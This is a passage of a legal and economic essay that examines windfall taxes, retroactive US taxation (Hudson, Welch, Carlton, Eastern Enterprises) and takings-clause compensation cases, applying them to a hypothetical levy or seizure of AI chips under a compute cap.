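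Opponents say the Council used an emergency power to avoid the veto. ExxonMobil's German and Dutch subsidiaries sued in December 2022. Vovk describes another case, T-775/22, in which the applicants argue that the regulation was fiscal and therefore needed unanimity. Impakter's *ExxonMobil sues EU over unprecedented windfall tax* quotes the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, which described the Council's approach as giving the EU "a form of exceptional and temporary taxation competence".

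Advocate General Rantos sided with the Council, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of his opinion, *Advocate General Rantos* (2026). He considered the contribution an urgent, temporary and proportionate response to the crisis, and he did not think it harmonized taxes. Governments could adopt equivalent national measures and extend the contribution to other companies with windfall profits. He also found no breach of property rights, because the contribution applied only to exceptional revenue for a limited time.

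His argument that the levy did not harmonize taxes is doubtful, because the regulation set a minimum rate and a common method of calculation, which is much of what harmonization usually involves. His argument about the emergency is stronger, since gas had suddenly become scarce, prices differed sharply between countries, and the measures expired. If the judges rely mainly on those facts, they can uphold the 2022 levy without giving the Council a general power to tax by majority vote.

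In December 2026 that question was still open. The judges heard the Belgian, Irish and Italian cases together on 9 June (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Hearings*, 2026). They began deliberating after Rantos delivered his non-binding opinion on 22 October. Direct actions to annul the regulation, including T-775/22 and T-759/22, were pending before the EU's General Court in February 2026. If the Court of Justice accepts Article 122 as the regulation's legal basis, the companies in those actions will lose their main argument about voting rules.

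### The energy shock of 2026

War in Iran and the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz pushed energy prices up again in 2026. In August six member states called for a windfall tax on oil companies, according to Euronews' *Six EU countries push for windfall tax on oil companies* (2026). Finance ministers discussed one in September. The Irish Times' *EU ministers mull windfall tax on excessive profits of power companies* (2026) quoted the argument that the companies' earnings were "not on the basis of enterprise or innovation". This is the argument from desert again, which still doesn't establish who should have the money.

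The EU's tax chief told Reuters in October that the EU was examining a bloc-wide windfall tax, according to Offshore Engineer's *EU Weighs New Tax on Oil and Gas Windfall Profits* (2026). The EU had not adopted one by late November. The treaty usually allows majority votes on energy and environmental policy but requires unanimity for mainly fiscal measures, which gives every member state a veto. A legal study described in Euronews' *EU windfall tax on fossil fuel profits legally feasible, study finds* (2026) suggested that the EU could avoid that veto by designing a levy around climate or energy goals instead of revenue.

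Acting on its own, Poland passed a tax on the excess profits of fuel companies, which President Karol Nawrocki signed but also sent to the Constitutional Tribunal for review. Andrzej Marczak, a tax adviser at EY, told Rzeczpospolita that countries should perhaps discuss a permanent legal framework for windfall taxes, like the laws that govern states of emergency. He would make such taxes temporary, apply them only to income above the ordinary level before the crisis, and forbid applying them retroactively.

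### Legal basis, duration and base for a levy on chip rents

Member states could each tax chip rents under their own tax laws without waiting for the others. But companies could then move their computing to a country without the tax, although a monitored cap might make chips harder to move. A common EU tax would normally need unanimity. The EU could not avoid this requirement by using the article behind most of its single market rules, because that article excludes fiscal measures.

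Article 122 might support a levy for the first year or two of a cap. Severe difficulty in obtaining chips would fit its wording, but the EU could hardly present the shortage as an unforeseen emergency if it had created the cap itself. Its case would be stronger if other countries had imposed the cap and European users suddenly faced much higher prices. In either case, the Council would need evidence of harm to users, not just of large profits for holders, as it had with electricity bills in 2022.

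A short levy would achieve more with chips than with land or hydroelectric dams, because two years could cover much of the remaining life of the chips that holders owned when the cap began. If the cap continued for decades, however, repeatedly renewing an emergency levy would undermine the argument that it was temporary. The EU would then need all its members to agree, or would have to leave the matter to national parliaments.

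The solidarity contribution's base would work badly for AI companies because many of them are growing fast. Suppose a cloud company's annual profits were €10 million, €20 million, €40 million and €80 million, then €160 million in the year of the cap. The average of the first four years is €37.5 million, and 120 percent of that is €45 million. The company would owe 33 percent of the €115 million above that, or about €38 million, even if the cap had not affected its profits at all. A company with thousands of H100s that was losing money on its AI services would owe nothing.

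The electricity cap offers a better model because it measured revenue for each unit sold. A levy could apply to rent above a published hourly price for each type of chip, with a margin for error like the one in the €180 figure. The Electrabel ruling suggests that EU law could allow estimates for companies that use their own chips, if those estimates were representative of the market. Officials would have to use prices from actual deals, not advertised ones. They would also have to raise the threshold when demand alone would have increased rents, an adjustment that the fixed €180 cap did not need in its seven months.

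## Silver in 1934: a US tax on gains already made

American courts let legislatures tax past gains more freely than German courts do. The *Silver Purchase Act of 1934*, passed that June, committed the U.S. government to buying large amounts of silver. The purchases would raise the price, so Congress also imposed a 50% tax on profits from private silver sales, including sales made up to five weeks before the Act became law. A trader who had sold during those weeks challenged the tax in the Supreme Court and lost. His case is probably the closest American precedent for a levy on gains that chip holders have already made from a government policy.

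### Half of every profit on silver

The Act's goal was for silver to make up a quarter of the monetary value of the country's gold and silver stocks. Until silver reached that share, the Treasury secretary had to keep buying it, at home or abroad, though he could choose when and at what price. He could pay no more than 50 cents an ounce for silver already in the United States on 1 May 1934. The policy eventually raised the price from 45 to 81 cents, according to Mystic Stamp's *1934 1¢ Silver Tax, carmine rose, perf 11*, but this is a stamp dealer's page and so only a rough guide to metal prices.

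Anyone who sold silver at a profit owed

tax = 50% × (selling price − cost − allowed expenses)

and paid by sticking tax stamps on a written record of the sale. Storage, insurance and transport counted as allowed expenses, but interest and overheads did not.

The formula did not estimate what silver would have cost without the government's purchases, but Congress did distinguish a rise in the market price from ordinary trading profit. Suppose a dealer bought silver at 45 cents, the market price rose to 50 cents, and the dealer sold to a jeweler for 52 cents. The dealer could reclaim the tax on the 2-cent margin and owed it only on the 5-cent rise in the market price. For a mining company, the Act set the cost at the market price when the company produced the silver, so the company owed no tax on its profit from mining. A levy on chips could similarly let a cloud company keep whatever it earned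 above the going rental price.

Congress also stopped owners from raising their recorded costs just before the tax began. Suppose an owner who had paid 35 cents an ounce sold at 45 cents in late April 1934 and bought the same amount back within thirty days. The sale was too early to tax, but the Act treated the new silver as if it had cost 35 cents. Chip holders might similarly sell machines at a high price and buy them back shortly before a levy.

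Under the Act, traders generally could not offset gains with losses. A trader who gained 5 cents an ounce on one lot and lost 5 cents an ounce on another still owed 2.5 cents an ounce on the first, unless the loss came from certain hedging trades. Investors' usual complaint that windfall taxes take a share of gains but give no relief for losses fully applies here.

### *United States v. Hudson*

On 3 May 1934 a trader named Hudson bought futures contracts for 500,000 ounces of silver. He sold them on 23 and 29 May at a profit of $8,621.96, less than two cents an ounce. The Silver Purchase Act became law on 19 June and applied to sales from 15 May, so he had to pay half his profit in tax. He sued for a refund and won in the Court of Claims. The court added in *Hudson v. United States* (1936) that Congress had plainly imposed the tax to stop perfectly legal transactions, not to raise revenue.

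The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *United States v. Hudson* (1937), with no dissent. The Court held that the tax was a special income tax despite the stamps, because sellers owed it only on a profit and in proportion to it. Congress could therefore charge it on top of the ordinary income tax. Congress had also long backdated income taxes for short periods, to cover the weeks a bill spent in Congress or the part of the year that had already passed. The Court found 35 days of backdating reasonable because lawmakers had been under strong pressure for months to buy silver, and President Franklin Roosevelt had recommended a tax of at least 50 percent in a message to Congress on 22 May.

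Hudson could hardly claim surprise, since he made both sales after Roosevelt's message. But the message came too late for him to avoid the tax, because he had bought his contracts three weeks earlier and would owe it whenever he sold them. The Court also approved the tax for all 35 days, including a week before the message.

On this reasoning, Congress could introduce a levy bill on the day it announced a chip cap and tax rents earned from that day, even if it debated the bill for several months.

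### Surrender at 50 cents an ounce

The government soon added a second method. On 9 August 1934, Roosevelt ordered owners to deliver most silver in the continental United States to the mints within ninety days. Under the *Proclamation by the President Directing United States Mints to Receive Silver* (1934), the mints credited owners with silver's official monetary value of about $1.29 an ounce and deducted 61.32 percent as a minting charge, which left 50.01 cents. The Act required the government to pay at least the recent market price, in keeping with its constitutional duty to pay just compensation. Owners who disobeyed could lose the silver and owe a penalty of twice its monetary value.

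The order targeted hoarded silver rather than silver in use. Owners could keep coins, finished articles such as tableware, and up to 500 ounces for industrial or artistic work. Businesses that needed more could apply for a license. In November, *Executive Order 6895-A* (Roosevelt, 1934) made most of these exemptions permanent for silver that qualified on November 7.

The two methods divided later gains very differently. Suppose an owner had bought 10,000 ounces at 45 cents. The owner received $5,001 for surrendering them, a profit of $501, which the Act did not tax because the delivery was compulsory. If the owner had been free to wait and sell at 81 cents, the profit would have been $3,600, or $1,800 after the 50% tax. The surrender therefore cost the owner far more than the tax would have, although the government paid full price on the day.

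A government could apply the same method to chips by buying them all when a cap began, before their price rose. Holders would have no windfall to tax. But ten million H100s at the 2025 price of $31,000 would cost $310 billion, and the government would have to run the chips or find someone to rent them. A levy requires no purchase and leaves the chips with people who know how to use them.

Congress repealed the Silver Purchase Act in 1963, through *Public Law 88-36*, but courts still cite *Hudson*.

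### How far back a tax may reach

The year after *Hudson*, the Court accepted a much longer delay. In March 1935, to pay for unemployment relief, Wisconsin had taxed certain dividends that were tax-free when shareholders received them in 1933. One shareholder, who had owed no state income tax for 1933, received a bill for $545.71.

In *Welch v. Henry* (1938), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld Wisconsin's 1935 tax on income from 1933. The Court held that a retroactive tax violates due process, the constitutional guarantee against arbitrary deprivation of property, only if it is too "harsh and oppressive" in the circumstances. Wisconsin's legislature normally met every two years, so 1935 was its first real opportunity to tax the income after seeing the 1933 returns. The Court also cited a September 1916 tax on munitions makers' profits, which Congress had applied to the whole year. Like a levy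 on chips, that tax fell on an industry with exceptional demand.

*Welch* distinguished income from gifts. In the 1920s the Court had struck down taxes on gifts completed before the tax existed, because a donor who had known about the tax might not have given. Shareholders, by contrast, would not refuse a dividend just because the state might later tax it. Chip rents are like dividends, because an owner earning $2.75 an hour would almost certainly have rented out the chip even knowing that Congress would later tax part of the extra 40 cents that came from the cap. An owner who sold the chip outright has a better complaint, because the tax might have changed that decision.

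Three justices dissented in *Welch*. They accepted that legislatures could backdate general changes to an income tax, but objected that Wisconsin had reached back two years and singled out a small group for a special charge. This objection would also apply to a late levy on a few dozen chip owners. The majority answered that the group had paid no tax on this income before. That answer would not apply to chip holders if they had already paid corporate tax on their rents.

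The modern rule comes from a case about a tax loophole. In October 1986, Congress gave estates a deduction for selling shares to employee stock-ownership plans, which hold a company's shares for its workers. Congress meant to encourage owners to sell their companies to employees, but forgot to require that the dead person had owned the shares. That December, Jerry Carlton, an executor, used estate funds to buy 1.5 million shares in the telephone company MCI. Two days later he sold them to MCI's employee plan. The estate lost $631,000 on the sale, but the deduction reduced its tax by $2.5 million. Congress had expected the deduction to cost $300 million over five years, but the loophole could have raised that to $7 billion. In December 1987, Congress closed the loophole retroactively, back to October 1986.

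In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the estate. The Court held that a retroactive tax needs only a legitimate purpose and a rational means of achieving it. Congress could reasonably correct an expensive mistake, and it had acted promptly and gone back only slightly more than a year. Carlton had relied on a correct reading of the law, but the justices answered that "Tax legislation is not a promise". In *N.K.M.*, European judges instead protected expectations that rested on a statute. Chip holders would have a weaker claim than Carlton, because no American law had offered them a reward for buying chips before a cap.

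Justice Sandra Day O'Connor agreed with the result but wanted a firmer limit. She thought a tax that reached back further than the year before the legislative session would raise serious constitutional questions. Under her limit, if Congress passed a levy on chip rents in 2029, it could tax rents from 2028, but taxing rents from 2027 would be constitutionally doubtful. She also thought Congress could not impose a "wholly new tax" retroactively, even if the revenue would be useful.

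Justices Antonin Scalia and Clarence Thomas agreed with the result in *United States v. Carlton*, though they called the amendment harsh because it made Carlton's $631,000 outlay worthless after Congress had invited it. They believed that due process limits only how the government must proceed, not what a legislature may enact. They also pointed out that raising revenue is always a legitimate purpose and that every retroactive tax raises revenue, so every such tax would pass the majority's test.

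Later events have partly confirmed them. A 2017 law taxed Americans on profits that certain foreign companies had accumulated since 1986. In 2022, a federal appeals court assumed the tax was retroactive but still upheld it, because it prevented shareholders from getting a windfall by never paying tax on those profits. The court treated the thirty-year period as only one consideration. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Retroactive Federal Tax Legislation and Due Process* (2026), it remains unclear whether a long period alone can invalidate a tax, and new taxes are more open to challenge than changes to old ones.

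This appeals ruling should not encourage Congress to wait, because the shareholders' windfall was an escape from tax, whereas chip holders' rents would already be subject to ordinary income tax. A surcharge on those rents would be much easier to defend in court if Congress passed it within a year. *Hudson* suggests that courts would treat it as an additional income tax, while a fixed charge per chip would look like a wholly new tax.

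### Eastern Enterprises and the retired miners

Congress did go too far in a 1992 law on health care for retired coal miners. The law required companies that had once employed the miners to pay into a common fund. Eastern Enterprises had moved its mines to a subsidiary by 1965 and sold its interest in the subsidiary in 1987. The government still made it pay for more than 1,000 miners who had worked for it before 1966, which was likely to cost $50 million to $100 million in total.

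In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel*, the U.S. Supreme Court (1998) ruled for Eastern five to four, but the five did not agree on why. O'Connor and three other justices found a taking. They considered the size of the burden, the company's reasonable expectations when it invested, and the character of the government's action. Eastern had left the industry before the mining companies promised lifetime benefits in the 1970s, and the law charged it for employing people thirty to fifty years earlier.

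Justice Anthony Kennedy also thought the charge unconstitutional, but under the Due Process Clause. He saw no taking because the law ordered the company to pay without affecting any identified property, such as a plot of land or a bank account. The four dissenters agreed with him about the Takings Clause but thought the charge fair. Eastern had profited from the miners' work, had helped to create an expectation of lifelong care, and had received about $100 million in dividends from its coal subsidiary after 1965. Justice Stephen Breyer asked why, if an order to pay someone else were a taking, every tax would not be one too.

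So five justices struck down the charge, and a different five thought the Takings Clause did not apply to it. A court considering a chip levy would have no majority reasoning to follow. Holders could point out that they, too, were a small group facing a large bill, and their case would be stronger if the money went to start-ups instead of the treasury. Kennedy's warning that legislatures might use retroactive laws against unpopular groups would also help them. A charge on each chip would relate to identified property, which might weaken Kennedy's reason for rejecting a takings claim, but Breyer's point about taxes would still apply.

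But the cases differ on the fact that mattered most, which is that Eastern had to pay for promises other companies made after it left. A holder would pay out of a gain it had received. If a cap added 40 cents an hour to rents, an owner of 10,000 H100s would gain about $105 million over three years, roughly the highest estimate of Eastern's bill. A levy of half that gain would leave the owner $52.5 million better off than without the cap. *Eastern Enterprises* would become a serious obstacle only if the levy ignored the size of each holder's gain or came many years later.

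### Taxes that Congress must divide among the states

Even a levy on future gains must take a form the Constitution allows. Congress must divide a direct tax, such as a tax on owning property, among the states by population. It need not divide taxes on income, activities or transactions this way, but transaction taxes must be uniform across the country. *Ptasynski* concerned this uniformity rule.

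Dividing a chip tax among the states by population would make the rate per chip vary absurdly from state to state. Suppose Congress wanted $1 billion from a million chips. A state with 10 percent of the population would owe $100 million. If it had 400,000 chips, their owners would pay $250 per chip. In another state with the same population but only 10,000 chips, owners would pay $10,000 per chip. In practice, Congress therefore has to avoid taxing ownership. The population rule does not bind the states, which have long taxed property.

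Sales of chips and rents from them are easy to tax under these rules. It is harder to tax an unrealized gain, which the owner has not yet turned into money or other property by selling the asset or receiving a payment.

Charles and Kathleen Moore brought the case that came closest to settling the question. In 2006 they invested $40,000 in an Indian company for a 13 percent share. The company made large profits but paid them nothing, and the 2017 law on foreign profits left them owing $14,729 in tax. They argued that they had realized no income, so the law was taxing their shares as property. The government replied that the Constitution does not require realization and that requiring it would threaten other taxes, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Declines to Decide Whether Sixteenth Amendment Requires "Realization" to Tax Income*.

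In *Moore v. United States* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the tax by seven votes to two without deciding whether the Constitution requires income to be realized before it is taxed. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, writing for five justices, held that the company had realized the income and that Congress could attribute it to the shareholders. Two of the other four justices also accepted this tax, but all four thought the Constitution requires realization, so a tax on the rising value of unsold assets would have started with four votes against it.

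A tax on unsold chips has a further weakness, because chips usually lose value. In the earlier example, a cap meant that a $25,000 chip lost $3,000 in a year instead of $10,000. Congress would have to call that smaller loss income. That is harder to defend than calling a rise in the value of shares income, and the argument could fail even if the Court never required realization.

### Chips that a firm never rents or sells

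Suppose an AI company runs its own 10,000 H100s and a cap adds 40 cents to the hourly rental value of each chip. The company gains about $35 million a year by avoiding a cost that rivals without chips have to pay, but it receives no cash from the gain. The silver tax did not reach gains of this kind, since an owner who kept a bar in a vault or made it into spoons owed nothing until a sale.

Congress could tax the company's profits from selling AI services, which it has certainly realized. If the rivals raised their prices to cover higher rents, the company could charge more too, and part of its windfall would become profit. But if competition kept prices down, or the company was still losing money, an income tax would collect nothing from the windfall. Congress could instead tax the $35 million as if it were rent that the company paid to itself. The company would answer that it had realized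 no such income and that the tax was really a tax on its property, and *Moore* does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

A charge on using the chips would probably be safer. The dissent in *Welch* describes an earlier case about a tax on anyone who had owned or chartered a foreign-built yacht for more than six months. The Court classed it as an excise on use, not a tax on ownership. Congress could similarly charge for each hour that an H100 runs. At half the added 40 cents, the AI company would pay about $17.5 million a year, and nothing for idle chips. Holders might object that the distinction between use and ownership is artificial, since nobody owns an H100 except to run it. An hourly charge is less open to that objection than a flat annual fee, because the bill depends on how long the owner runs the chip.

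Congress could also make whoever receives the windfall pay a charge on use. That would be the tenant if they hold a long lease at the old price, and otherwise the owner.

The drawback of a charge on use is that it may be hard to backdate. It would be a new tax on a voluntary act, much like the gift taxes that the Court struck down in the 1920s, and the yacht tax is no precedent for backdating because it was not retroactive. Congress could probably backdate a surcharge on rental income by several months under *Hudson*, but it would be wise to charge companies for running their own chips only from the day the law took effect.

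## Wartime tugboats and pepper: what the United States must pay for scarce goods

In 1934, the US government took most privately held silver early in its buying program, before the price had risen far. Chips seized after a cap had taken effect would cost more, unless courts let the government exclude the price increase the cap had caused. If an H100 is worth $30,000 under a cap and $20,000 without one, as in the earlier example, just compensation for a million chips would be $30 billion with the scarcity premium and $20 billion without it. Two Supreme Court cases about goods requisitioned during the Second World War bear most directly on which figure is right.

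### The tugboat and the government's own demand

In March 1942 the Coast Guard sold a worn-out 1895 tug to a man named Cors for $2,875. He spent $5,699.78 on repairs, did much of the work himself and took the boat to New York. That October the War Shipping Administration requisitioned it to heat fuel oil for warships. The agency offered $9,000, and Cors asked for $20,000. The Court of Claims put the market value at $15,500 and found that $5,000 of this was a wartime increase, due to both busier harbors and the government's need for vessels.

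A 1936 law barred the government from paying for any increase in a ship's value due to "the causes necessitating the taking or use". In *United States v. Cors* (1949), the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that, on the facts of the case, the Constitution did not require the government to pay more. Justice William Douglas reasoned that the market price is an unfair measure of compensation when the government's own urgent demand has inflated it. The government could deduct any increase due to its need for that type of vessel, its earlier requisitions of similar vessels, or a reasonable prospect that it would take the vessel in question.

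The Justice Department had wanted to deduct every increase caused by the war, but the Court allowed a deduction only for the increase caused by the government's activity in that market. Cors could keep whatever value his money and labor had added. The Court also asked how much of the increase was already in the $2,875 he had paid, because the government, as the seller, had already collected that part.

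Justice Felix Frankfurter, writing for three of the four dissenters, thought the majority had misunderstood why the price rose. In his view, nobody trading in tugs was likely to bet that the government would take back a boat it had just sold. Earlier requisitions had made tugs scarcer, but the price rose because private operators competed for the remaining boats. They would have paid just as much if an expanding company had bought the requisitioned tugs instead. Frankfurter also doubted that anyone could separate the effect of the requisitions from everything else in a wartime economy.

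Later events supported his doubt. When the case returned to the Court of Claims in 1951 as *Cors v. United States*, the majority deducted nothing. Chief Judge Jones thought deducting nothing was no more justified than deducting the whole increase. He would have made a rough deduction of $1,500, because the government had requisitioned sixteen tugs while Cors owned his. The government had won on the principle but could not prove an amount, and it could easily have the same trouble with chips.

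### Pepper at the legal ceiling price

Commodities Trading Corporation began stockpiling black pepper in 1933. Pepper prices rose and fell in fairly regular cycles, and the company planned to sell when they were high. In December 1941 the government set a ceiling price close to the market price. Imports then dried up, and by early 1944 nobody was selling. That May, the War Department requisitioned about 760,000 of the company's 17 million pounds.

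| Possible measure of compensation | Cents per pound | Total for 760,000 pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Legal ceiling price | 6.63 | $50,000 |
| What this pepper had cost the company, including storage | 12.7 | $97,000 |
| Court of Claims award | 15 | $114,000 |
| Company's claim | 22 | $167,000 |
| Market price after controls ended in 1946 | 50–60 | $380,000–$456,000 |

In *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court awarded the company the ceiling price for its pepper. It rejected the "retention value" that the Court of Claims had included for the company's right to hold the pepper until controls ended. Justice Hugo Black, writing for five of the seven justices who took part, wrote that nobody in 1944 could have known when the controls would end or how far prices would then rise. Retention value would also have favored owners who could afford to withhold their goods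 over those who had sold to the government at the legal price.

Black accepted the ceiling prices as just compensation because they had to be "generally fair and equitable", owners could challenge them in court, and most businesses had no way to get more. He did not treat every price set by law as just compensation. An owner who proved a special hardship could still receive more, but having paid more than the ceiling price was not enough.

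Frankfurter agreed that retention value was too speculative, but would have considered the company's costs if the lower court could measure them fairly. The company had apparently handed over its most expensive bags of pepper. Justice Robert Jackson also rejected retention value, but objected to using the ceiling price as the sole measure because Congress had said that nobody had to sell at that price. The government could now set a low price on the ground that sales were voluntary, and then force an owner to sell at it.

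Jackson's objection would apply to chips. A government could cap production, limit the resale price of an H100 to $20,000 and then requisition chips at that price. Under the pepper ruling, this would probably be lawful if the price limit applied to all sales and was generally fair, and if owners could seek court review. A company that had bought chips for $30,000 each before the limit would lose $10,000 per chip. A stockpiler could not demand extra because it had hoped to sell later at a higher price.

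### Land beside a railroad and a ranch beside public land

In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the government needed land in California to reroute a railroad because a new dam would flood the old line. The government had committed to the project by August 1937, and a settlement called Boomtown grew up where the new tracks were likely to run. The government took strips of land in December 1938, and the trial judge later told jurors to ignore any increase in value after August 1937 that was due to the project.

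The Supreme Court approved the instruction. Justice Owen Roberts reasoned that if land was probably part of a project from the start, any such increase came from guessing what the government would have to pay for it. But if a new park made neighboring plots outside the original project more valuable, and the government later decided to take those too, it had to pay the higher price.

The Court went further in *United States v. Fuller* (1973). An Arizona ranch combined 1,280 acres that its owners held outright with 31,461 acres of federal land, where they grazed cattle under permits the government could revoke. The government took 920 of the private acres for a dam and reservoir. It valued them at $136,500, while the owners' witnesses gave values of up to nearly $1 million. The jury, which was allowed to consider the nearby grazing, awarded $350,000.

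The Court held, by five votes to four, that the owners could not claim the value that came from using their land together with the permit land. Justice William Rehnquist quoted the statement in *Cors* that the wartime increase was "a value which the government itself created". He drew a broader principle from the earlier cases, that the government may not have to pay for value it created or could lawfully have destroyed without taking the property. He warned against pushing this principle to its logical conclusion. If the government takes land near a post office, for example, it must pay for the value the post office adds, even though the government built it.

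Justice Lewis Powell wrote for the dissenters that *Cors* and *Miller* had excluded only increases in value due to the same undertaking for which the government took the property. The ranch's public grazing land would remain almost intact, and any private buyer would have paid for access to it. He asked whether the government could now ignore a gas station's location at a highway interchange because the government had built the highway.

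### The scarcity premium in the price of a seized chip

The government's best argument for paying $20,000 is that its cap created the other $10,000. Congress could destroy that value by repealing the cap, probably without owing holders anything. *Cors* also let the government deduct price increases caused by its earlier requisitions, which had reduced the supply of tugs much as a production cap reduces the supply of chips. An owner who received $20,000 would be as well off as if the cap had never existed.

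Holders could answer that any start-up would pay $30,000 for the chip, and that replacing it would cost them as much. The premium would come from users competing for computing rather than from bets on a government purchase. Frankfurter made the same point about the tugs. The premium would resemble the value a location gains from a nearby post office, and the government has to pay for that value.

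They could also rely on *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015). Raisin growers had to set aside part of their crop for the government under a program that supported raisin prices. Marvin and Laura Horne refused, and the government fined them. It later argued that any compensation should reflect what the raisins would have been worth without the program. Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for five justices on this point, found no support for that hypothetical price and used market value. He also pointed out that the government itself had fined the Hornes the market value of the missing raisins.

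In *Pung v. Isabella County* (June 2026), a case about a house sold for unpaid taxes, the U.S. Supreme Court called market value the default measure of compensation when the government takes property for public use. It also repeated that courts may depart from this measure if market value is too hard to find or if using it would cause "manifest injustice to owner or public".

Compensation for chips should depend mainly on why the government takes them. If the law that created the cap also provided for a later buyout, the chips would be within the project from the start, as in *Miller*. The government could then argue, even on Powell's narrow reading, that it need not pay the premium. If the army seized a cluster three years later for an unrelated purpose, holders would have a much better claim to $30,000. *Horne* makes the government's position uncertain even with a planned buyout, though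 less so if the government had never used the higher price itself.

Leaving out the premium could still treat some owners unfairly. If the government paid $20,000 each for the chips it seized and let other holders keep chips worth $30,000, those whose chips were seized would lose a windfall that their competitors kept. A levy on the other holders would largely remove that complaint. The government should also deduct only the value the cap added, and pay for any increase due to demand, like the one from busier harbors in *Cors*.

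### Seizure, price limits and orders to switch off

After *Horne*, seizing chips would almost certainly be a taking. According to SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, the Court held that the government must pay for personal property just as it must for land. The growers had a right to any net proceeds from the reserved raisins, but the law firm Faegre Drinker (2015) notes that there was a taking even if the owner kept some of the property's value. Letting owners share in the rents from seized chips would therefore not prevent a taking, though it could count toward what the government owed.

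Courts would be much more lenient toward rules that leave chips with their owners. In *Penn Central* (1978), New York City had refused to let a railroad company build an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. The Court found no taking under the three-part test that O'Connor later applied in *Eastern Enterprises*. The company could earn money from the station as before, and it could transfer some of its unused building rights to other sites.

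*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) is closer to chips because it concerned goods people had acquired before a new rule. Federal regulations banned the sale of objects containing feathers from protected birds, even if the birds had been killed before the law protected them. Traders lost the most profitable use of their stock, but the Court found no taking because they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them.

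Under these cases, Congress could probably limit the rent of an H100 to $1.80 an hour when the scarcity price would be $2.75. Owners could keep using their machines and would earn close to what they would have earned without the compute cap. A ban on large training runs would also leave most chips with other uses. But a limit on rents would give the windfall to the customers who got chips at the low price, not to the treasury.

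An order to switch off a chip permanently is a harder case, because the owner would keep the machine but it would be nearly worthless. The Court held in *Lucas* (1992) that a rule which removes all economic value from land is usually a taking, but added that owners of personal property should know that new regulation might make their goods worthless. Chip owners could reply that the government had in effect taken their chips, especially if inspectors removed or destroyed them. If the machines stayed in place and a rule only forbade their use, compensation would be far from certain. According to the draft treaty, the Takings Clause might apply to moving chips. Much would depend on the details of each order.

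In 2026, the Supreme Court could have clarified where physical taking ends and regulation begins. A California water district complained that the federal government had appropriated water the district had a right to use. According to the Washington Legal Foundation's *United Water Conservation District v. United States* (2026), a lower court had treated the redirection of water as regulation, which makes compensation much less likely. The foundation supported the district, so it had reason to stress the harm. On 2 March, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *United Water Conservation District v. United States*. That left the ruling in force but did not endorse its reasoning.

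### Payments for permission to keep a chip

A government might require holders to pay for a license to keep their chips running. The main precedents for such payments concern building permits. The Supreme Court requires that a city's demand for land in exchange for a permit be connected to the harm the project would cause and roughly proportional to it. Otherwise, a city might use its power to refuse permits to obtain land without paying for it.

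In *Koontz v. St. Johns River Water Management District* (2013), the Court held by five votes to four that a demand for money must meet the same requirements as a demand for land. Coy Koontz wanted to build on part of his Florida property, which included wetlands. The district would give permission only if he built on a smaller area or paid to improve public land elsewhere. In *Sheetz v. County of El Dorado* (2024), the Court applied this approach to fees set by legislation as well as to demands that officials make case by case.

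A license fee based on a chip owner's windfall might not meet these requirements, which compare a charge with the harm an activity causes, not with the profit it brings. Suppose a chip earns an extra $3,500 a year because of a cap, and inspecting it costs the public $100. A fee of $100 would be easy to justify as a cost of regulation, but a fee of $1,750, half the windfall, would need another basis. *Koontz* relied heavily on the connection between the payment and a particular piece of land, so courts might not extend it to chips. But *Horne* also limits what the government can demand in exchange for permission to do business. Faegre Drinker quotes the Court as saying that selling produce in interstate commerce is not a special government benefit.

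The dispute over permit fees continued after *Sheetz*. A petition filed in February 2026 asked the Court to decide whether the government must prove that a fee is roughly proportional, according to SCOTUSblog's *Sheetz v. El Dorado, California*. The Constitutional Accountability Center, an advocacy group, argues that the county's traffic fee was not a taking, because the framers saw nothing wrong with making landowners contribute to the common good.

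Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by taxing the windfall without making the right to operate a chip depend on paying the tax. An auction of permits to buy new chips would also be less vulnerable to legal challenge than a fee on old ones, because bidders would not risk losing chips they already own.

### Subtracting a holder's gains from its losses

If the government took some of a company's chips and its compute cap made the rest more valuable, it might want to subtract that gain from the compensation it owes. *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (Midpage) cites *Bauman v. Ross* (1897) for the rule that benefits to an owner's remaining property can reduce compensation for the part taken. *Bauman* arose from a plan for new streets in Washington, D.C. A road across a large plot might take some of the owner's land but make the rest worth more.

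If the government took 1,000 of a company's 10,000 H100s and the cap raised the value of the other 9,000 by $10,000 each, the company would gain $90 million on the chips it kept. Compensation for the 1,000 it lost would be $20 million without the premium or $30 million with it, and fully offsetting that gain would reduce either sum to zero.

However, the rule may not apply to separate chips. Justice Owen Roberts explained in *Miller* that courts consider land a unit if the owner has used and treated it as one. They do not charge an owner for benefits to separate neighboring plots unless a legislature provides for it. Chips working together in a training cluster might count as a unit, but machines rented to different customers in different cities would be much more like separate plots.

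The same issue came up in the raisin case. The reserve raised the price of the raisins that growers could sell, and Justice Stephen Breyer, joined by Justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Elena Kagan, argued that under *Bauman* courts should count this benefit toward the growers' compensation. The majority refused, so the government would take a considerable risk by relying on such an offset for chips.

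An offset would also recover windfalls unevenly, because it would reduce payments only to companies whose chips the government took. A rival with 10,000 chips, none of them seized, would keep its entire $100 million gain. If the aim is to collect the windfall, a tax on all holders would do it more consistently.

### Why an ordinary tax is not a taking

A tax takes money from its owner, but the government does not have to pay it back as just compensation. The Constitution gives Congress a separate power to tax, which would be useless if each taxpayer could demand a refund. Taxes also divide the cost of public services under general rules, whereas a taking usually makes a particular owner give up a particular thing. The legal scholar Richard Epstein argues in *Takings* (1985) that taxes are takings too, and must be justified by what taxpayers receive in return. American courts have not accepted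 his view.

Some cases near the boundary between taxes and takings are difficult. The majority in *Koontz* reaffirmed that taxes are not takings, but Kagan objected in dissent that courts would struggle to tell a tax from a payment demanded for a permit. Justice Samuel Alito replied for the majority that the distinction was harder in theory than in practice. The Court had also suggested in 1916 that a tax could be so arbitrary that it amounted to confiscation, though courts have almost never found such a tax. A levy of half the rent added by a cap would be far from that extreme, but a charge of $30,000 on every $30,000 chip, payable by handing over the chip, would look like a seizure.

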